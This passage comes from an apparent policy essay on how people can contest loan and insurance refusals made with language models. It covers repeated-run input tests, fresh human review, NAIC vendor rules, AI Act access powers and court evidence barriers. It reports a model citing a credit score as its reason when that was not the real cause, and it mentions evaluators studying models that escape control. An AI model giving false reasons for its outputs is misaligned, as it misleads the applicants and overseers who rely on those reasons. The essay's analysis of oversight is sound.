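Removing a payslip is also a poor way to find out whether the model misread it, because the file then shows a month without income, which could itself look unstable. Substituting a corrected or clearer version is a better test, but even a careful edit can change several things at once. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model approved a loan application in flawless English and rejected one with the same finances and frequent grammatical errors. It gave the credit score as its reason for the rejection, though the score was the same in both. If a bank retypes a crumpled payslip and the answer changes, the neater text may be the reason.

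The same file can also get different answers, because a language model usually picks each next word partly at random. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model applied written criteria to short fact sheets and answered "approve" or "deny". The researchers looked for borderline cases and found 65 that the model approved in one, two or three out of four runs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language model graded 82 items twice and gave 71 of them the same grade both times. Grading was a different task, but the result suggests that one changed answer proves little.

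Each query costs money too. If one run of the file cost 5 cents, the 320 queries above would cost 16 euros and a LIME explanation with 5,000 samples would cost 250. The bank can save money by using a cheaper model for part of the work. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) presents a method that queries the hosted model only once, then uses a smaller, open model to calculate which parts of the input mattered. This saves a lot of money, but the explanation then depends mostly on the behaviour of a model that was not used in the refusal.

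Counterfactuals are harder to compute for a hosted model. Wachter and colleagues computed theirs with the optimisation techniques that engineers use to train neural networks, which require access to the weights. A bank without that access has to search by trial and error. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) studies this kind of search, but someone still has to specify the permitted changes and a scale for measuring them. The bank could derive a scale from its earlier applications. The bank also needs the same model version that refused the applicant. Wachter and colleagues recommend computing counterfactuals at the time of the decision or archiving the model. A customer of a hosted service normally cannot archive the model, so it has to compute them at the time of the decision.

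### A test of the payslips

The bank doesn't need a full ranking of factors to find out whether the two overlapping jobs caused the refusal. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) sets out a more direct approach, which is to run the original and an edited input many times, then measure how far the answers shift and whether chance could explain the shift. For the loan, the bank could prepare four versions and run each 40 times. These results are invented:

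| Version of the file | Approvals in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 4 (10%) |
| Payslips retyped, with an irrelevant line added | 6 (15%) |
| Payslips retyped, with a line stating that both jobs continue | 30 (75%) |
| Payslips from one employer removed | 12 (30%) |

The retyped version with the irrelevant line is a control, and it shows that neater text and an extra line make almost no difference. The line about the two jobs raises approvals 60 percentage points above the control, with a margin of error of about 17 points. If the line had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million tests. With only five runs of each version, one approval against four would also be a 60-point gap, but chance alone would produce it about one time in five.

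Removing one employer's payslips gives an ambiguous result because it removes both the apparent job change and part of the income. The whole test takes 160 runs and would cost 8 euros at 5 cents each, a small expense for a loan of 12,000 euros.

The test doesn't show what happened inside the model, which may have read the dates correctly all along and taken the new line as reassurance. For this appeal, it may be enough that adding a true statement about the applicant's jobs turns most refusals into approvals. A later section covers the evidence on whether explanations from outside a model describe what it did.

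Explaining a refusal would need more care, because several reasons can apply at once. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examines such refusals under fixed rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a home suitable to live in. Either fact alone rules them out. If they learn only about the assets and reduce them, the agency will refuse them again because of the home. In six of the seven sets of rules studied, nearly all refusals with two or more separate reasons would still stand if the applicant dealt with only one.

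The bank could make the same mistake in its test. If the applicant's debts were also high enough to cause a refusal, the approval rate would stay low after the bank corrected the jobs, and the bank might conclude that the misreading was harmless. It should therefore change the jobs and the debts separately and together, as in the earlier example with two entries.

### What the applicant gains on each ground of appeal

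The test is most useful when a fact is wrong. It shows that the error mattered, so the bank can't easily say it would have refused anyway. Still, a loan officer who reads the payslips and decides again would settle the matter faster.

If the applicant objects to the reason, the bank can compare how often the model approves two files with the same total income, one from a single employer and the other from two. Both files would state clearly that the employment continues. A much lower approval rate for the file with two employers would show that the model counts a second employer against applicants. The applicant could then argue that it shouldn't.

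Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision about that person depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They say their method can't provide the statistics needed to test a system for bias. It would not help show, for example, that most applicants with several part-time jobs are women.

The repeated runs may also cast doubt on whether the bank should have used the model at all. If the unchanged file gets "approve" in 18 runs out of 40, the refusal was close to a coin toss, and the bank would struggle to defend a system that decides this way.

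The applicant can't run any of these tests alone, because the bank has the model's instructions and controls access to it. The bank also chooses which versions to try and which results to report. Wachter and colleagues suggest letting individuals or outside auditors send their own queries to the system, which would remove much of the bank's control over the result.

### Supervisors who accept such methods with conditions

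In draft guidance, the Dutch data protection authority rejects the available techniques as insufficient for opaque models. Financial supervision experts Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) are more accommodating in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises financial supervisors. The paper gives their own views, not the bank's.

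They regard counterfactuals as suitable for ordinary customers, and SHAP and LIME as useful for showing which factors counted. But they warn that explanations from all these methods may be inaccurate, change drastically after a small change in the data, and look plausible when they are misleading. They therefore suggest that supervisors require several methods for complex models and set stricter standards for riskier uses.

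Supervisors could also allow a model that falls somewhat short of those standards, provided that it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, they could require frequent tests of whether its output stays consistent, closer human oversight, and readiness to switch the model off quickly when it goes wrong. This resembles Rudin's proposal to compare black boxes with interpretable models, but supervisors would accept a black box more readily.

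The paper summarises 2025 guidance for insurers from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Under that guidance, an insurer could allow a complex system only if it is used with explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME. If the risks are high or the tools have limitations, it could consider a simpler model instead. The association considers it particularly important to explain decisions on claims.

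Bank supervisors differ on models that banks buy. American guidance from 2011 lets banks that lack full information about a model rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the results with other models, which is close to the payslip test. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a bought model unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more doubtful about language models than about complex models in general, and think their lack of explainability may confine them to low-risk activities. Refusing loans is hard to describe as a low-risk activity. They also found that existing guidelines on managing models don't explicitly cover a bank's responsibility to the customers its models affect, and they think the guidelines should. Until the guidelines change, a bank can satisfy its supervisor with a SHAP analysis without ever showing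 it to the applicant.

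## The view that a person should decide the case again

Some people think an appeal should examine the decision and not the model. On this view, the bank owes the applicant a decision supported by good reasons, and a person can judge those reasons on the evidence, whatever the model did. For example, a loan officer who compares the two sets of payslips can see within minutes that both jobs continue, without running the model.

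A fresh decision also moves work from the applicant to the bank, because the bank has to look at the facts again. A counterfactual such as "continuous employment would have been enough" leaves the applicant to work out that the bank has the facts wrong. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) likewise argues that the organisation using the AI should have to show that its decision was fair, and that the person contesting it should not have to prove it was unfair.

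### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

The view rests on a distinction between explaining a decision, which means describing how it came about, and justifying it, which means giving reasons for accepting it. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to a refused loan. A bank that tells an applicant their income was below its threshold has explained the refusal, but the applicant may still ask why the threshold is where it is. The bank begins to justify the refusal when it adds that the threshold keeps people from taking on repayments they cannot afford.

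Even a perfect explanation of a model's answer may not justify the decision. That the model mistook two continuing jobs for one job lost and another found would fully explain the words "unstable income", but it would be a reason to lend. Conversely, the applicant's debts might be a good reason to refuse even if they played no part in the model's answer. This is why Dignum, Michael and colleagues, in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, hold that contesting a decision takes more than an explanation.

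Scholars disagree about what makes a justification good. Henin and Le Métayer, whose work Tajouri and colleagues discuss, think it must show that the decision meets a standard outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues think an outside norm is not always necessary, and that a justification succeeds when the person can accept it after an exchange of arguments. Henin and Le Métayer's test seems safer for appeals, because some applicants will never accept a sound reason for refusing them, and a bank could persuade others to accept a poor one.

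Tajouri and colleagues themselves describe how a justification can mislead. In their example, a company automatically rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood and says that it wants to support the local economy, but its real motive is to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse candidates. If any respectable reason is enough, a bank can also refuse a loan first and find the reason later. A fresh decision prevents this only if the reviewer is free to approve the loan and applies criteria that the bank wrote down beforehand.

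### Reasons drafted by a language model

Public authorities in the EU generally have a legal duty to give reasons for their decisions. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asks whether authorities can meet this duty with reasons written by a language model. Suppose a model drafts a refusal of a building permit and correctly states that the house would stand too close to its neighbour. The draft may be lawful even if the model actually produced a refusal because many refusals in its training data came from the applicant's street.

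Pesch, a lawyer at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, argues that an authority breaches its duty if it sends out the draft without meaningful human involvement, because the stated reasons don't show which factors counted. But if an official checks the draft thoroughly and adopts its reasons, Pesch considers them the official's own, even if not a word changes, and the model has only made the decision faster.

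Two other legal scholars, Fink and Finck, take a stricter position. They argue that an authority can't give proper reasons for an automated decision unless it can disclose how the system weighed the factors.

Pesch's position is more convincing where an official has worked through the file. Judges sign opinions that their clerks drafted, and nobody asks how the clerk arrived at the wording. But Pesch also warns that a persuasive draft tempts officials to sign without scrutiny, and that outsiders will struggle to tell when this has happened. Even an honest check is a narrower task than deciding, since an official can find no fault in a draft and still miss a payslip it leaves out. Nevada's referees do something between checking and deciding, because they hear the claimant but work from the model's draft. For an appeal, supporters of a fresh decision would have the reviewer write the reasons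 before seeing any draft.

### Four ways to write a right to contest

A law that merely says people may contest a decision guarantees none of this. The American law professors Kaminski and Urban sorted such rights into four types in 2021, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises. A lawmaker can fix the details in advance, such as deadlines and the form of a complaint, or leave them to whoever applies the law later. The lawmaker can also regulate only the procedure, or add the grounds on which a person can win. Applied to loans, the four types might read as follows:

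| | Procedure only | Procedure and grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Details fixed in advance | The bank must answer a written objection within 14 days | The bank must answer within 14 days and withdraw any refusal that rests on a wrong fact about income |
| Details left open | The applicant may contest the refusal | The applicant may contest a refusal that rests on wrong facts or unreasonable criteria |

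The wording of Article 22 of the GDPR is closest to "the applicant may contest the refusal". A bank bound only by those words could pass the objection to a clerk who rereads the model's output and confirms it. Supporters of a fresh decision therefore need a law, or at least a bank policy, that specifies the details and the grounds. Kaminski and Urban, however, would not let a new decision replace the explanation. They want people to get notice, an explanation, a chance for human review and a way to have errors corrected.

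### A fresh decision on the loan

The figures and the bank's criteria in this example are invented.

1. **The bank prepares the file.** A colleague gives the reviewer the application, the original payslips and bank statements, and the bank's written lending criteria. The colleague holds back the model's output, any summary it made and the refusal letter. Only refused applicants appeal, so the reviewer could still guess the first result. The bank can make this harder by mixing appeals with new applications.
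2. **The reviewer reads the originals.** The payslips show 1,150 euros a month from one employer and 950 from another, and both series run through the same twelve months. The reviewer notes this before speaking to the applicant, who may well bring up the words "unstable income".
3. **The reviewer hears the applicant.** Asked about the two employers, the applicant says that both jobs are permanent and offers the contracts.
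4. **The reviewer applies the criteria.** The bank treats income as stable if it has arrived every month for a year, and wants at least 300 euros left over after the repayment. Living costs of 1,300 euros and existing debts of 150 leave 650 of the 2,100 euros. At 6% interest over four years, a loan of 12,000 euros costs about 282 euros a month, so 368 remain, and the application passes.
5. **The reviewer writes down the decision and the reasons.** These refer to the payslips and the criteria, so the applicant, a manager or a court could check each step.
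6. **The reviewer opens the model's output and records any difference.** The model returned "decline" and "unstable income", while the payslips show twelve months of unbroken pay from both employers. If the model had noticed something real that the reviewer missed, such as a second loan on page nine of a bank statement, the reviewer could change the decision, but would have to say why and let the applicant respond.

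The second step reveals the error, and the record made in the last step lets the bank search for other applicants with two employers. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review requires much of this, but it doesn't require the reviewer to see the payslips before seeing the model's output.

### Citron's doubts about hearings

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) gave an early account of why a hearing might not be enough when government agencies use software that applies programmed rules. Citron argued that automation devalued hearings because people did not get meaningful notice of what had happened, and because hearing officers tended to presume that the computer was infallible. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which she co-wrote, adds that systems for public benefits often lacked audit trails, the records that would have helped people find the reason for a decision.

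The order of steps in the loan example is meant to keep the officer from deferring to the model, since nobody can defer to an output they haven't seen. Because the reviewer works from the payslips, a missing audit trail also does less harm than it would if the applicant had to prove where the model went wrong. Poor notice remains a problem, because a person who doesn't know they can appeal won't get a fresh decision.

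Citron also objected that programmers change policy when they turn it into code, so the code determines the result rather than the published rule. Discovering these changes through individual hearings is slow. She proposed an inquisitorial form of quality control, in which officials investigate the system themselves, to replace part of what hearings used to do.

### Predictions and prices

The payslips settle the loan case because the model got a fact wrong, but sometimes there is no wrong fact to correct. Suppose an insurer's model estimates an 80% chance that a claim is fraudulent. If the insurer rejects the claim as fraud, a reviewer can look at the receipts and photographs, hear the claimant and decide whether the claim is fraudulent. But if the insurer uses the score only to hold back payment during a three-month investigation, an honest claimant has nothing to disprove, because a genuine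 claim can still resemble a group of claims of which four in five were false.

Prices are even harder for a person to review, because no reviewer can tell from a file whether a life insurance policy should cost 38 or 46 euros a month. The reviewer can correct a wrong date of birth, but then needs the model to calculate the new price, so the appeal still depends on the model.

Supporters can reply that many predictions feed into decisions made on grounds a person can check. A bank can't look up whether someone will repay, but it can decide that steady income and 300 euros to spare are enough. An insurer can require concrete evidence before it delays a payment. This reply is weak for prices. A person who objects to the price itself, rather than to an entry in their file, needs either a readable formula or a regulator who examines the model.

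### Patterns across many cases

Suppose that in one year the model wrongly refuses 1,000 people who have two jobs, most of them women, and 30 of the 1,000 appeal to 15 different reviewers. Each reviewer corrects two refusals and has no reason to suspect discrimination, and the other 970 refusals stand.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) see contesting decisions as a valuable way to discover systemic errors. The written differences make that possible here, because someone who reads all 30 records together will notice the two employers. Systemic errors are harder to discover this way when each refusal looks reasonable by itself. If the model approves some applicants with only 200 euros to spare and holds others to the full 300, a reviewer will correctly confirm the refusal of someone who has 250. The unfairness appears only when that person is compared with the applicants the model approved,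 who have no reason to appeal.

### Criteria that exist only in the model

The reviewer in the example had written criteria to apply. In the original loan case, the bank had only told the model to judge whether the income could cover the repayments. The model determined how much money had to remain and what counted as stable. A reviewer given the same instruction would have to invent a standard, and a colleague might invent a different one.

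Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that, in decisions about public benefits, automated factors never displace the criteria set in law. If a disability benefit depends on "medical necessity", the applicant must be able to show it with evidence that the system never considered. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that to contest a decision, people need to see the rationale behind it as well as how the system works.

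A private lender has more freedom to choose its criteria, and might object that it uses a model because the model detects signs of risk that nobody has put into words. If the lender wrote simpler criteria for appeals, it would have a second standard for applicants who complain. Some applicants whom the model had rightly rejected would then get loans because they persisted.

That is a real drawback, but the alternative is to refuse people on grounds that nobody at the bank can state. If a bank's reviewers often disagree with the model for this reason, the bank can improve the criteria or stop using the model. It can't honestly tell the applicant that the refusal followed its lending policy if it has no such policy.

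### The cost of deciding again

Tajouri and colleagues report that regional education authorities in France receive around 23,000 appeals a year from rejected university applicants. A single department may get another 500 to 1,000 requests directly, which can lead universities to send standard replies that their legal and academic staff prepared in advance. If each of 1,000 requests took 40 minutes, one person would need about 17 working weeks. Places are also limited, and one department head admitted that very good candidates may be turned away.

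Loans are easier because approving one applicant seldom means refusing another. The cost of deciding cases again also rises with the number of appeals, not the number of decisions. If a bank refuses 30,000 applications a year and one refused applicant in twenty appeals, it has to decide 1,500 cases again. At 40 minutes each, that takes 1,000 hours, which is less than one employee works in a year. The bank can pay for those hours out of what it saved by not having staff read every file the first time.

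Finding the fault in the system is a one-time cost, whereas fresh decisions cost money for each appeal. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, American courts decide how much procedure the government owes a person by weighing that person's interest and the risk of error against the cost of further safeguards. Citron objects that this test is poor at comparing the high fixed cost of working out a computer system's logic with the benefit of correcting many wrong decisions, which adds up over time. Suppose an investigation costs 100,000 euros and a fresh decision costs 40. The investigation is far too expensive for a single applicant, but it is the cheaper remedy if the same error would lead to more than 2,500 appeals. It could also help people who never appeal.

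The number of appeals may not stay low. Pesch points out that language models could also draft complaints for people who can't afford a lawyer. This would help many of them, but if half of the bank's refused applicants appealed, the 1,000 hours would become 10,000, or the work of about six full-time employees. The bank would then be tempted to let a model sort the appeals, and if that model misread an applicant's payslips, the appeal might never reach the reviewer.

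## The view that regulators, auditors and courts should get the access

A fresh decision corrects only the refusals that people appeal. Supporters of this view want public authorities, auditors and courts to examine the model on behalf of everyone it affects.

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that a right to an explanation would do much for people who face automated decisions, because most lack the time, money and expertise to use it. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives people information and wrongly assumes that this gives them control. They put more hope in the parts of the GDPR that don't depend on individuals, such as compulsory impact assessments and certification by outside bodies.

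An authority can also compare files, which no applicant can do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supervisor obtains 50,000 loan applications from a bank, 2,000 of them from people with two employers. The bank refused 45% of those 2,000, but only 20% of people with similar incomes and debts and a single employer. That is 500 more refusals than there would have been at the 20% rate. The supervisor could then make the bank fix the fault for everyone.

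The other main argument for giving access to officials is confidentiality. A model provider can reasonably worry that an applicant would pass its secrets to a competitor, but it has less reason to worry about an official, who would commit an offence by leaking them. The CJEU applied the same idea in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when it held that disputed trade secrets must be submitted to an authority or court. But the authority needs the power to demand the information, and regulators who supervise a vendor's customers often have no power over the vendor.

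### American insurance commissioners

In the United States, the states regulate insurance, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). An insurer needs a state licence and must let the state examine its records. A company that sells models to insurers usually needs no such licence, and an NAIC working group is trying to close this gap.

NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), the group's first draft, would have made vendors register before insurers could use their models in decisions that directly affect consumers. It covered pricing, underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), claims, marketing, fraud detection and utilization review (a health insurer's decision on whether a treatment is necessary). To register, a vendor would have had to describe how it tests, monitors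 and updates its models, and agree to give regulators documentation, test results and change logs on request. A state could have demanded a fuller filing on a particular model, including the main factors behind its predictions, for instance after complaints or because its methods were opaque.

#### Industry's objections

The draft drew 23 comment letters. According to the minutes in NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026), commenters generally supported consumer protection, but many opposed compulsory registration. Writing for the life insurers' association in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*, Gyger and Bayerle (2026) said they knew of no insurance code that lets a state create such a register. They also expected some vendors of general technology to stop selling to insurers, and pointed out that small insurers have less leverage to make a vendor register.

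In a letter published with Gyger and Bayerle's, the health insurers' association AHIP asked for an exemption for providers of general-purpose models, naming ChatGPT and Gemini. It thought these companies would probably not want to submit to the framework. The American InsurTech Council, which represents insurers and technology startups, objected that because compliance costs are fixed, small vendors would leave the market and a few large ones would take over.

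The point about legal authority is serious, since commissioners can't give themselves new powers by agreeing on a draft. But a state legislature can grant those powers by statute. AHIP's argument is less persuasive. If a provider won't answer a regulator's questions about a model that helps reject claims, the insurer has a good reason to use a different model.

Consumer representatives disputed how burdensome registration would be. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook told the working group that a light registration resembles the forms a vendor fills in for any new client. Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute said that when consumers complain about how an insurer calculated a claim payment, regulators reply that they have no mandate to investigate.

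#### The narrower draft of July 2026

In March the working group agreed to start with pricing and underwriting and to call the registration a registry, according to NAIC's *2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026). The next draft, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), appeared on 8 July and covers only property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies.

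| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance covered | All lines | Property and casualty |
| Uses covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Compulsory before insurers use the model | Voluntary |
| Documents on request | A condition of registration | A condition of registration, with deadlines |
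| Filing of the model itself | If a state asks for it | Under existing state rules, by the insurer or the vendor |
| If the vendor withholds information | The state may disallow the model | The state may forbid insurers to use the model |
| Who vouches for the vendor's controls each year | A senior officer | A senior leader with relevant technical expertise |

The July version is nominally voluntary, but a vendor that ignores a regulator's request can lose its insurance customers in that state. Because the ban applies to insurers, which the states already regulate, it also avoids much of the objection about legal authority.

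The loss of scope matters more to people who have been refused something. The July draft does nothing for someone whose car insurer rejects a claim or a patient whose health insurer won't pay for treatment. In February the group's chair, Jason Lapham of Colorado, said regulators had heightened concerns about automated tools in utilization review. The American InsurTech Council noted that more than half the states already let vendors file their pricing and underwriting models for personal insurance directly. The first phase would therefore mostly cover an area where regulators already have some access, and the working group has left the other areas for later.

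General-purpose providers may have got their exemption even though no clause states it. The July draft defines a model vendor as a company that develops, maintains or distributes a pricing or underwriting model for property and casualty insurers. A provider that rents out a language model for any purpose could argue that this definition does not cover it. If an insurer then wrote its own instructions for that model, as the bank did in the loan example, the regulator might be able to question only the insurer.

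The NAIC is not subject to open records laws, but state insurance departments are, and some might have to release a vendor's documents to anyone who asked. The draft therefore limits the sharing of confidential material to states that can legally protect it, and suggests that other states change their laws. Policyholders would have no access to the registry.

The group heard from commenters again on 12 August, and NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records no vote on the draft. Later that month, Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026) wrote in *NAIC Report* that the group aimed to present a version for adoption by its autumn meeting, which NAIC's *2026 Charges* lists for 16 November. They also describe a second project, a guide for state officials who examine the AI systems that insurers use. Twelve states began testing the guide in March. It may help policyholders sooner than the draft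 because it relies on the states' existing power to examine insurers, but insurers can't give examiners information that their vendors have never given them.

### What authorities may demand under the AI Act

The EU has gone further on paper. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access through the provider's programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention model weights, but this wording seems broad enough to include them. Under Article 101, a provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since August 2026.

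The Commission may evaluate a model only to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the provider's documents don't settle that question, or to investigate risks on a European scale. One misread set of payslips fits neither purpose, although thousands of them might show that the provider had left a known limitation out of its documentation.

National authorities supervise the systems that companies build on such models. The financial supervisor will usually do this for a bank's loan tool. Under Article 74, the authority can demand the documentation of a high-risk system and the data used to train and test it. It gets the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient.

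These powers work poorly in the loan example, because the bank built the tool on a rented model and would be the provider of the high-risk system. The authority would ask the bank for training data that the bank has never had. Under Article 75, an authority that can't finish an investigation without information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, and the AI Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. Until the requirements for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027, though, a national authority has little to check the tool against.

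Under Article 85, the applicant can complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account in its supervision but need not decide the case. A complaint to the data protection authority, which can question the model provider directly, is more promising for now. Under the GDPR, that authority must investigate to an appropriate extent and tell the applicant the outcome, and the applicant can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

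### How companies resist giving evidence

A court can force a reluctant company to hand over documents, and in the humanities grantees' case a judge ordered the government to search its files again. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines how companies and governments oppose such orders in cases about AI and older automated systems, and sorts their arguments into two groups.

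In the first group, the company argues that the other side does not need the evidence. It may say that a general description of the method is enough, that its own experts have already tested the system, or that a human made the decision and the system only helped. In the loan case, the bank could point to its lending policy, the vendor's accuracy figures and the loan officer's signature.

In the second group, the company gives reasons to withhold the evidence however much the other side needs it. The model may be a trade secret, the logs may contain other customers' data, or producing the material may cost too much. The company may also no longer have the evidence. This is a particular risk with hosted models, because the provider may have retired the version that made the decision.

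Together these arguments lead to what Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22". The applicant needs other applicants' files to show that the model marks down people with two jobs, but the court may not order the bank to produce those files until the applicant has shown some sign of a pattern.

Their clearest evidence concerns TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access to its source code, and the court did not order disclosure in 21 of them. In 2015, a California appeals court held that patents and published articles described the method well enough. A New Jersey appeals court disagreed in 2021, noting that the developer had written six of the seven validation studies himself and had a financial interest in the results.

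The New Jersey defendant was also lucky that experts had already examined the code of a similar program called FST. They had found that it ignored certain DNA data, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. The published method didn't mention this. The experts could examine the code only because a federal court had ordered its release in an earlier case.

A borrower may be better placed than these figures suggest, because American civil courts usually allow more access to documents than criminal courts do. However, the fault in FST was a rule that an expert could read in the code. A language model's source code contains no such rule, so access to it would help much less.

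Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can often replace another. If a company won't show the inside of a model, outsiders may learn as much by querying it, with enough computing power, and reading the logs of past use. (A later section covers how much testing from outside reveals.) They propose a test in which judges start from the legal claim to decide how much access is due, and consider proportionality and reasonable alternatives. An applicant who says the bank got a fact wrong would need only their own file. One who alleges discrimination would need the results for many applicants, or the chance to submit test applications under an expert's supervision.

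Even under such a test, it is hard to get evidence from the model provider. If the applicant sues the bank, the provider is not a party to the case, and Cen and colleagues note that courts protect non-parties more strongly against demands for evidence. It therefore matters a good deal whether the applicant can sue the provider too.

### The cases against UnitedHealth and Workday

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a federal case in Minnesota, families of elderly patients are suing a health insurer over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The tool is not a language model. The families allege that UnitedHealth cut off payment when the predicted time ran out, against the advice of the patients' doctors. They also allege that more than nine in ten appeals overturned the denial, but that only about one policyholder in 500 appealed.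 UnitedHealth replies that the tool guides care and does not decide coverage.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal law on Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, overrides them. He let the families continue with their claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith. The insurer's policy documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions, so the court could compare that promise with what happened. A magistrate judge has since ordered UnitedHealth to produce internal documents about nH Predict and its role in coverage decisions.

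To prove a contract claim of this kind, people need emails, staff instructions and records of who decided what far more than they need to know how the tool works. The loan applicant could use the same approach if the bank's terms promised that a loan officer would assess every application. But the order came more than a year after the families sued, and patients who need care after a hospital stay can't wait that long.

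Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and every application failed. He sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the court let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Mobley argued that the employers had delegated to Workday part of their traditional role of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The judge contrasted this with an employer filtering candidates in a spreadsheet it has set up, where the spreadsheet's supplier takes no part in the selection. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

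If other courts accept this reasoning, a system vendor whose loan tool recommends refusals would be in a similar position to Workday and would have to produce evidence as a defendant. The model provider in the loan example looks more like the maker of the spreadsheet, because the bank wrote the instructions. The provider could also argue that it did not know anyone was using its model to refuse loans. The comparison is imperfect because a spreadsheet applies the customer's rule, whereas the bank only told the model to judge whether the income was sufficient and left the standard to the model.

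### Two European liability directives

Most European courts don't have American-style discovery, in which each side must give the other the relevant documents before trial. The European Commission proposed two directives to make it easier to get evidence about AI. One became law but hardly applies to a refused loan, and the Commission withdrew the other.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If a claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

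This would suit the applicant, but the directive compensates only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the person did not use for work. An applicant who has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate has lost only money, and the directive's recitals state that purely economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. A patient whose health got worse after an insurer's tool wrongly cut off treatment might have a better chance, but would still have to show that the tool was defective and caused the harm.

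The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, had no such list of harms. It would have applied to claims under national law that someone's fault had caused damage, including claims about discrimination. A court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it if the claimant had first asked for that evidence and could show that the claim was plausible. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases the court could also have presumed that this fault caused the AI system's output.

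Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the loan applicant could have asked for such an order. But national law would still have determined whether they could claim for lost money, and several countries restrict such claims where there is no contract. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant must therefore rely on national rules on evidence and the GDPR.

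### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Developers of the most advanced models have begun to give outsiders a kind of access they rarely gave before. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like that of employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

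These evaluators investigate severe risks, such as models that escape human control, rather than loan refusals. But their work makes it harder for a provider to argue that giving any outsider access would endanger its secrets. If six people from a nonprofit can work inside Anthropic, a financial supervisor's experts presumably can too.

The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because a supervisor sends examiners without needing the bank's consent, while Anthropic and OpenAI invited theirs and agreed the terms with them. An auditor that depends on the company for continued access has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. An expert at the model provider also would not normally have the bank's instructions or the applicant's payslips, so someone would have to examine the bank too.

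Confidential access helps a refused person only if some of the results become public. An examiner could report that the model mishandles overlapping jobs without revealing its weights. The applicant could attach that finding to an appeal, and other banks could check their own refusals. If the examiner may tell only the provider, the applicant is no better off until the provider fixes the model, and refusals the fault has already caused will stand unless the banks learn of it.

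## Do explanations made from outside describe what the model did?

Most people who appeal a refusal will have no examiner's findings, only the reason in the refusal letter and perhaps the results of a test the bank ran on their file. In the loan case, the words "unstable income" came from the same model that returned "decline". The applicant knows what to dispute only if unstable income is what led the model to decline. Otherwise, the applicant may spend the whole appeal arguing about the wrong thing, and the bank has given a false reason without noticing.

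Much of the disagreement about appeals depends on how often explanations made from outside the model are wrong. The more often they are wrong, the more sense it makes to ban automating decisions that nobody can explain.

### How researchers test an explanation

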